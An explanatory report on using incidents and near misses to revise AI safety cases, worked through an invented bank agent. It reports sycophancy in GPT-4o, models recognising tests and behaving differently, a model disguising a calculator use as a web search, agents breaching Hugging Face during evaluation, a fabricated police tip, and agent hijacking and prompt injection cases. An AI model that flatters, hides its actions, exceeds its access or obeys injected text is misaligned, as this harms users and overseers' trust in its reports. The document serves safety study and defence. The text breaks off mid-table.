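# Using incidents and near misses after release to revise an AI system's safety case

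## Safety cases, authorisation and the evidence that deployment adds

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write them, as do aircraft makers and armed forces, usually because someone has to decide whether a system may run and wants to see the reasoning first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the practice spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, as critics complained that checking a design against fixed rules did not make developers examine the safety of the whole system. AI developers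 adopted the idea around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme in 2024.

Both papers borrow their definition from the British Ministry of Defence. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a chapter of the ministry's online guidance for equipment projects, defines a safety case as providing a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The burden of proof lies with the developer, and Buhl and colleagues assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces a reader otherwise. Test reports and checklists of good practice do not meet that standard on their own, because they don't explain why the results show that the system is safe.

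### The parts of a safety case, in an invented example

Suppose a bank gives its customers an AI agent, a language model connected to the bank's account software. A customer types a request, and the agent changes an address, a payee or a transfer limit. The customer sees each change on screen and must confirm it before it takes effect. The bank and its figures are invented.

The top claim in the invented bank's safety case is that unauthorised account changes occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions. A change is unauthorised if the customer did not ask for it, and it counts only once it takes effect. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that can be true or false. The bank's top claim qualifies because the bank could count the changes and find that the claim was wrong. The sub-claim beneath it is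 that the customer confirmation step stops 99% of wrong changes. The bank also has test evidence from 300,000 simulated sessions, none of which had an unauthorised change.

The argument in a safety case is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument. The gap would be just as serious at the bank, because finding zero bad changes in 300,000 simulated sessions only establishes how the system behaved in the simulator. To reach a conclusion about customers, the bank has to argue that simulated customers ask for the same sorts of things as real ones, and that the simulated account software responds as the real software does. It also has to argue that people read a confirmation screen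 before they tap it, which simulated customers cannot show.

Those assumptions about use and setting belong to what Buhl and colleagues call the "scope" of a safety case. The other three parts are the objectives, the arguments and the evidence. An objective defines what "safe enough" means. Their illustrative objective for a very capable general-purpose model is a probability below one in ten million a year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The bank's limit of 1 in 100,000 sessions is an objective for a much smaller harm.

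Developers have some choice in how they argue for an objective. They can argue that the system is not capable enough to do serious harm, as Buhl and colleagues expected most early AI safety cases to do. The bank cannot argue this, because its agent is meant to change accounts. It has to use what they call a control argument, which is that the system could do the harm but safeguards prevent it. A safeguard is any technical or human measure meant to prevent or limit harm. The bank's main safeguard is the confirmation step, so its argument depends heavily on the 99% figure.

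### What an authorisation covers

Authorisation is formal permission to operate a system, which may come from a company's own release body, a customer or a regulator. Buhl and colleagues describe the usual process, in which the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to the people with the power to decide. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate. When a British defence project needs outside approval, its safety case records the regulator's approvals and rejections alongside the evidence that led to them.

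The Ministry of Defence sometimes allows a project to go ahead with conditions, called "caveats", while information is still missing. ASEMS tells the responsible official to consider how to inform the people who need to know about the caveats, how to enforce them, and whether they create hazards of their own or interact badly with each other. At the invented bank, a caveat might cap the transfer limits that the agent can set.

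Permission to deploy, with or without caveats, covers only the version of the system and the setting that the safety case addresses. If the bank replaces the language model, its 300,000 simulated sessions are evidence about an agent that customers no longer use. Buhl and colleagues therefore want the scope to state which changes the existing case allows for and which require a new one. Their sample case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. Defence practice is similar but leaves more room for reuse. One report may cover several minor variants of a system, with an appendix for each, and a contractor who wants to rely on earlier service data has to show that it applies to the updated system.

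AI products make this harder to police. Lee and colleagues point out that in older branches of engineering, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and the safety justification stays largely unchanged until the next design change or certification cycle. Many AI applications, however, depend on a model that another company maintains and may update outside the product owner's control. The invented bank could therefore end up running a system that nobody authorised, without having decided to change anything.

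Feakins and colleagues think that the AI literature has adopted only part of the idea of a safety case. They complain that it mostly focuses on justifying release, on the grounds that the developer tested the system and found nothing bad. In safety engineering, the safety case runs from early design to decommissioning, and anything less risks what they call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They include Buhl and colleagues in this criticism, which seems a little harsh because Buhl and colleagues tell developers to keep updating the case after release. Their paper also includes the measurement that the bank needs. If a safety case estimates how often a technique for refusing harmful requests succeeds, the developer should track how often it succeeds in service. The two groups disagree over how much of a system's design history belongs in the safety case,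 but agree that experience in service should change it.

Safety cases have long been used, but it is uncertain whether they prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners think they are. They also cite critics who say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. That criticism would be fair if a safety case stayed the same after events had contradicted it.

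### Counting what happens in service

Lee and colleagues list operational data as one type of evidence, alongside test results, expert judgement and formal methods. Like the others, it supports some claims in a safety case and undermines others.

In its first month of service, the invented bank's agent handles 2 million sessions and attempts 36 wrong changes. The confirmation step stops 30 of them, and the other six take effect. Those six are incidents, events in which the system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. The 30 stopped changes are near misses, events that could have become incidents if a safeguard, a person or luck had not prevented them.

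The 2 million sessions are the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for an event and the denominator of its rate. Under ASEMS, reports on equipment in service should give the rate of safety-relevant events, and a list of incidents alone is not enough to calculate it. The right exposure depends on the claim. It is the number of sessions for the bank's top claim, but only the 36 wrong changes for the confirmation step, because the step had nothing to stop in every other session.

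| The invented bank | In the safety case | First month of service |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 300,000, simulated | 2,000,000, with customers |
| Unauthorised changes | 0 | 6 |
| Rate of unauthorised changes | claim: fewer than 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 333,000 |
| Wrong changes that the confirmation step stops | claim: 99% | 30 of 36, or 83% |

On these figures the top claim seems to hold, but the sub-claim does not. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 20 unauthorised changes in 2 million sessions, and the bank had six. But if the confirmation step stopped 99% of wrong changes, fewer than one of the 36 should have got through on average. The overall rate is still inside the limit, but the weaker step leaves much less margin. If the step stopped 99% of wrong changes, the agent would have to attempt about 2,000 in a month of that size before 20 got through, whereas at 83% it would take only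 120. So few events are also consistent with a range of true rates, which can be estimated with statistical bounds, and the count includes only the changes that somebody noticed.

Some authorities define "incident" more narrowly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), concerns "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions,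 so a wrong change at the bank might qualify. The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection, text that an attacker plants to give the agent orders, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

That exclusion doesn't suit the bank, because its top claim covers account changes whatever their cause, and a customer whose payee has changed is no better off if a criminal told the agent to do it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "incident" more broadly, to include attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, which suits a safety case better. There is less disagreement about near misses. The three agencies value them because they may reveal weaknesses in controls, and the bank's 30 did so by making it possible to calculate the 83%.

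All 36 events belong in the hazard log, the maintained list of ways the system could cause harm, with their causes, safeguards and status. ASEMS's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) describes the defence version, which covers possible accidents as well as those that have happened, and separates safeguards already in place from those only planned. Staff update the log whenever a relevant incident occurs. They never delete a hazard; they close it and record the justification, so that later readers can see what was decided, when and why. They also review the log at intervals to check that the arguments in the safety case are still valid. The bank would have had an entry for unrequested account changes from the start, with the confirmation step as the safeguard. After the first month, that entry contains 36 events and a stopping rate that does not match the one in the safety case.

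### From an event to a revised authorisation

The response to an event follows a fairly fixed order. The operator detects and records the event, then looks for its cause and for the extent of condition, which is how widely the same fault is present in other versions, settings, products or past records. To work out which claims the event undermines, the operator looks for defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them) and checks safety performance indicators, which are quantities measured in operation, each with a threshold that puts one claim in doubt when crossed. The operator then compares the number of events with the exposure and decides whether the system may keep running. Next, it repairs the system, tests the repair, and reports to the authorities and to independent reviewers. Whoever gave the original authorisation decides whether the revised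 safety case still justifies it.

Real cases can teach a good deal about these steps, but many of the best-documented AI cases of 2026 arose in testing, training or internal use, not in released products. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece from December 2026, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, all from training or evaluation. (His own tally, which is harder to check, is over 80.) About half reached an outside party, and the victims included Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the Australian government's Medicare portal.

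The cases had real consequences for outsiders, and they show how operators overlooked events, misjudged their test set-ups or took months to confirm a breach. A bank can learn from these mistakes, but it cannot calculate a failure rate from the cases, because an evaluation may set an agent a task that no bank customer would ask for, such as breaking into a computer, and there are no customer sessions to divide the count by.

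Official guidance from the three US agencies is also aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies add only that the practices may apply to deployers too. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to study monitoring after release, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

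## Why some behaviour appears only after release

The invented bank saw no unauthorised changes in 300,000 simulated sessions, then six in its first month with customers. This could have happened even if the simulator was perfectly realistic. At the first month's rate of 3 per million sessions, 300,000 sessions would produce 0.9 unauthorised changes on average, with a 41% chance of producing none.

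A larger test would probably have caught some of the behaviour that appears only after release. Other behaviour stays hidden however many tests the developer runs, because it depends on conditions the tests lack, such as real customers, the full set of production servers or a determined attacker. The two kinds need different remedies, so an operator that finds new behaviour after release needs to know why testing missed it.

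### Rare behaviour and small tests

Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.01). Over 100 million conversations after release, the operator should expect about 100 cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour before release, the developer would need to run about 3 million test conversations and have every answer checked.

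*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to learn more from a small test. An ordinary test puts each query to the model once and records a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model answers a query safely 499 times in 500, an ordinary test will almost certainly record a pass, while their method records a risk of 0.2%. As the number of queries grows, those with the highest risks account for much of the danger.

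The forecast extends the trend in those highest risks. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), because extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) gives reason to expect the highest scores to lie close to a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger n.

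In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 queries fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then fail about 1 time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 time in 60. A test of 1,000 queries in which none failed more than 1 time in 10,000 would therefore have been enough to predict a query that fails quite often.

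Most of the experiments simulated attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their settings, some of which used only 100 test queries, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they reassure a developer who ought to worry. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must often have missed by far more.

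The paper acknowledges other weaknesses in the method. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample of queries can change its slope. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires six. To save computing time, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any answer that would have helped an attacker.

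The invented bank would not need to extrapolate far, because 2 million sessions is less than seven times the number in its test. A more important limitation for the bank is that Jones and colleagues assumed that queries after release would be of the same kind as those in the test, and did not study what happens when they are not.

### Users and the effects on them

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, even though the company had tried the update on real users. The model flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a safety concern for people who had mental health problems or tended to rely on the system emotionally. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

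OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before releasing the update. Offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and amount of use suggested that they liked it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

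OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had yet produced a test in the release process. The users in this case were not malicious, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

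A bigger A/B test would not have helped. People often like being agreed with, so the model's excessive agreement improved its score, and testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the problem. The company was then checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had probably helped to distort it.

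OpenAI lacked a measure of whether the model agreed with people when it should not have, and of how that affected them. It also admits that it had not fully recognised how many people were now using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. A test set written for the previous year's users would have given too little weight to the conversations in which flattery could do the most damage.

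The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The invented bank could make a similar mistake if it judged its agent by how quickly customers confirm changes. Customers who no longer read the confirmation screen will get through it faster.

### Faults between components

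In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. Combinations are hard to test because there are so many, and a model in service is only one part of a large system. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and offers them through its own service and two cloud companies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in this infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, although the models themselves had not changed.

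| Fault | Began | Effect | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
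| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5; possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The routing error grew because of an unrelated change on 29 August, when engineers made a routine adjustment to how they spread traffic across servers. The change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the worst hour came two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. On the two cloud services, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%, so a tester who checked only there could easily have missed the error.

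The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes vanished and added a workaround. The following August they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. Whether that fault occurred depended on apparently irrelevant details, such as which operations ran beforehand and whether the debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

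Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that makes a mistake and corrects it still gets full marks on a benchmark that scores only the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not at first connect them with the traffic change it had made that day.

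According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change to Claude Code in spring 2026 was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A programming error made it discard reasoning on every later turn as well, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault only affected sessions that had been left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that the public uses.

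The same update describes an instruction to write shorter answers. Several weeks of testing revealed no problems with it. Engineers tried a broader set of evaluations only after complaints, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue from similar failures that safety is a property of the whole deployed system and cannot be judged from the model alone. Their perspective paper has no new data. Anthropic's cases concern quality, with no reported injury or loss, but they are still relevant to safety. At the invented bank, the kind of fault that puts a stray character in a chat answer could put a wrong digit in a payee's account number and send a customer's money to a stranger. If the bank tested its agent on one kind of server and customers reach it through three, its 300,000 simulated sessions cover only part of the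 released system.

### Attackers who adapt

A failure rate of one in a million conversations is a poor guide to risk when an attacker can choose the conversation, because the attacker keeps trying until something works and then uses it again.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product, released in July 2025, that gives a model a web browser, a terminal for running code and access to a user's accounts with services such as Google Drive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

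OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two traditional security flaws. At first, CAISI thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted material takes control of the agent's actions, and the combination succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

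The technical account comes from OpenAI itself. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI helped both companies find security problems, but leaves the details to the companies' blog posts. OpenAI describes what an attacker could have done and mentions no real attack.

CAISI's staff are professional testers, and with more time they might have found the same flaws in the early version, before release. The more useful lesson for a safety case is that judging the flaws harmless at first was reasonable only while the other protections held. That judgement failed when somebody found a way round them. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, and everyone, including criminals, can get that kind of help from the day of release.

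Jones and colleagues' forecasts left out attackers who adjust their queries to the model's answers. The invented bank's first-month rate has the same weakness. If a criminal learns in the second month how to make the agent propose a new payee, the rate from then on will depend on how many customers the criminal can reach.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in service under the same conditions, but it may not if it can distinguish a test from real use.

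*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, covering both ordinary chat and programming agents. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange looked like part of a benchmark. Each record's score was the share of answers that called it a test. The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

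The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families in the study, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored highest. Claude Opus 4.6, which already has a successor, had the highest score overall.

The exact values call for some caution because the real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. The conversations' style also affected the results, since every model that judged them rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues propose a correction for this effect, but the range of 0.76 to 0.89 does not include it.

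They also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked directly, and they treat the answer as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. There is less evidence on whether a model acts on what it notices. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an experiment from Anthropic's own safety report on that model. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, it became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator. Most other results hardly changed. Anthropic sees some reason to think that the model might take part in misuse more readily in service than in tests. It also suggests a more innocent explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the suspicion would protect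 real users too.

A developer that relies on an easily recognised benchmark now also has to defend the assumption that the model didn't behave differently because it recognised the test. Li and colleagues want safety cases to account for this possibility, and they suggest publishing a recognition score beside each safety result.

### What better testing can recover

Developers can make tests look much more like real use by building them from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then check the new answers for unwanted behaviour. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations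 from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed.

Replaying real traffic largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed traffic as a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations. The method can also find behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues show that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. That model had learned to use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. Williams and colleagues worked this out after the release, so it is weaker evidence than a warning given beforehand.

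The results on rates are mixed. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a behaviour's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, replay did no better on the researchers' main statistical measure than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was again for calculator hacking, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real service, which engineers can reduce. They left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results are least informative about some of the uses where an agent can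 do the most damage.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. Giving a model under test real tools can harm outsiders, as OpenAI found in 2026 when its models compromised Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. The company has a second language model imitate the tools for its programming agents. Once that model could consult the original code and past tool results, an automated judge could barely tell the imitation from the real tools.

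Tests against adaptive attackers also work better when they start early and continue. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It had prototypes and internal information that no outside attacker would have, and it produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute attacked them again. By the end, bypassing them with a general method required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. Such testing makes attacks harder, but it cannot reveal attacks that have not yet been invented.

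Rare behaviour is still the hardest to detect by replaying past conversations. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million. Past conversations also come from people using an older product, who will ask for different things once the new one can do more.

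At the invented bank, replaying the first month's conversations would give a fair idea of how often the next version of the agent proposes a wrong change. It would not show how many of those changes customers would stop, because the replay ends before anyone reads the confirmation screen. A small trial with real customers would not settle that either, because at a rate of 36 wrong changes in 2 million sessions, a trial of 10,000 sessions has about a 16% chance of containing any. The bank could plant wrong changes in the trial, but it would have to warn the volunteers that it was testing the system, and they may then read the screen more carefully than they would at home.

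## Detecting and recording incidents and near misses

The invented bank has to learn from real sessions how many wrong changes customers stop, because neither a replay nor a small trial can show this. It counted 36 wrong changes in its first month, but only because somebody noticed each one and there was enough evidence for staff to classify it. The bank cannot revise its safety case in response to events that nobody notices, and it may revise the wrong part if an event is badly recorded.

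### Who notices, and what they miss

Automated log review is the only method that can cover every session, and it works best on events that look odd. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute's team contained the incident within an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*. A wrong payee change at the bank doesn't look odd, because it passes through the same software as a correct one and differs only in not being what the customer wanted.

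Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop said that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may not capture prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent, as ExecutiveGov reports in *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that operators monitor four layers: the model, the harness (the software around the model), the host computer and the network. The guidance also recommends canaries, which are decoys that an agent should never touch while it stays within its limits.

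The security executive who wrote the TechRadar piece objects that this list omits the accounts, access tokens and permissions through which a deployed agent acts. Other systems record their use, so those records are independent of the agent. The executive has a commercial interest, but the argument is sound for the bank, whose account software logs every payee change regardless of what the agent reports.

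To find wrong changes, the bank has to compare each change with what the customer asked for. A second language model could do this. Suppose it flags 90% of the sessions with a wrong change and, by mistake, 0.1% of the others. In the first month it would flag about 32 of the 36 real events and about 2,000 harmless sessions, so staff would have to read roughly 63 alerts to find one wrong change. Reviewing only sessions in which the agent proposed a change would considerably reduce the false alerts. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewing model, because both read it. The October guidance tells operators to attack their own monitors in tests, and to assume that the output under review may contain something designed to defeat those monitors.

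Users notice effects that nobody wrote a rule to detect. User feedback helped OpenAI recognise the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and complaints led Anthropic to faults that its evaluations had missed. But users report only what they can see and care about. A customer who spots a wrong payee and cancels the payment has lost nothing and will rarely phone the bank. Call-centre staff may hear a customer mention in passing that the assistant "got confused", and such remarks are useful if staff know where to report them.

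Outside researchers mostly find weaknesses before anyone is hurt. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. Of the 285 that came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, only five involved actual harm. What researchers find also depends on who is looking. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 75 came from a single security website, and none of those involved harm. People looking for security holes have little reason to consider problems that start with a customer's innocent confusion.

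Third parties affected by an incident sometimes notice the damage before the operator does. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. But third parties may not know that an AI agent was involved. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and according to TechRadar it went undetected for 72 days.

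NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. At the bank, the first sign of a wrong payee change may be a call from a plumber who hasn't been paid. The plumber may not be a customer and knows nothing about the agent, so whoever takes the call needs to be able to look up what last changed the payee's details.

Near misses seldom become public. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of them did real harm. The registry probably has so few harmless failures because hardly anyone publishes them, not because they seldom happen. The bank will therefore likely have to get nearly all its near misses from its own logs and staff.

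### Setting the threshold for a near miss

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The definition applies to "SI agents", but the agencies use "super intelligence" for any AI, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is. An SI agent is an AI system that can interact with its surroundings, take in information and act autonomously towards a given goal. The bank's agent probably qualifies, even though its capabilities are modest.

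The agencies' definitions are hard to apply when the agent proposes a payee change that nobody requested and the customer cancels it. A control incident requires "significant" uninstructed actions, but it need not affect anyone outside the company. One member of staff could call the cancelled change a near miss because the confirmation step held, while another could call it an incident because the agent had already broken the bank's rule against proposing unrequested changes. They would be disagreeing about whether the agent's action was "significant". The agencies tell each operator to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work.

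The bank could settle the argument with a rule tied to its safety case, counting an event as a near miss only if an unauthorised change would have taken effect had it not been stopped. A cancelled change that the customer never wanted counts. If the agent misreads a message and asks the customer what they meant, the event does not count, because no change was pending. A customer's change of mind about a transfer limit does not count either.

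Moving the threshold would change what the count can be used for. The bank could save staff time by recording only wrong changes that put more than £1,000 at risk, but then it could no longer check whether the confirmation step stops 99% of wrong changes, because that claim covers the small ones too. If it recorded every cancelled screen instead, the real events would be hard to find among the changes of mind. The bank can test the rule's wording by having two people classify the same 50 sessions separately, then revising the rule where they disagree.

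The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed, apparently because they distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. When an agent follows instructions that a criminal hid in text, the trouble starts with the criminal, and security teams already have procedures for that. A TechRadar article describes the exclusion as a blind spot for the companies that end up as victims.

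The exclusion causes a more practical problem for detection, because nobody knows whether there was an attacker when an event first comes in. Staff who applied the agencies' definition at that point would have to guess the cause before investigating, and would discard some events because they guessed wrong. The bank should record every unrequested change first and add the cause later.

### What the record has to contain

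In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) identify the possible causes of an incident, then the evidence that would test them. They consider the agent's design and training, the circumstances it was working in, and what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads or misjudges something. To distinguish these causes, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. They recommend that companies put some of this material in their incident reports and keep the rest for investigators who ask.

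One of their examples shows why logs should cover an agent's tools as well as its conversations. A customer-support agent looks up each customer's order history through another piece of software, which sometimes rejects the lookup because it has received too many requests. The agent then gives generic advice. A log of the conversation alone would include the poor answer but not the failed lookup that caused it.

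Public incident databases rarely include this sort of detail. Ezell and colleagues point out that because reporting is voluntary, the databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Kumar and colleagues tried to collect more detail from public sources. Each record in their registry needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation, and has fields for how much autonomy the agent had, what its tools could do, how the trouble began and what happened to any safeguard. If the source doesn't establish one of these details, the researchers mark it as missing.

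Too few sources reported how powerful the agents' tools were, how much money was lost or whether safeguards worked, so Kumar and colleagues left all three out of their main analysis. Whether safeguards worked is what the invented bank would most like to learn from other companies' experience. In 113 of the 487 records, even the agent's part in the event was open to debate. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so there is no independent measure of how often two readers would agree. The bank should record these details at the time, because outsiders will not be able to reconstruct them.

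Suppose a customer of the invented bank gets an invoice from a plumber and summarises it with a separate app. The customer pastes the summary into the bank's chat and asks whether the amount is the same as last year's. The summary ends with a suggestion to update the plumber's account number. The agent treats the suggestion as a request and prepares the change. The customer only wanted to compare the amounts, and cancels when an unexpected confirmation screen appears.

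| Field | Entry in the invented bank's record |
|---|---|
| Model and system version | Language model, fixed version 3.2; the bank's instructions to it, revision 14; account software, release 8.1 |
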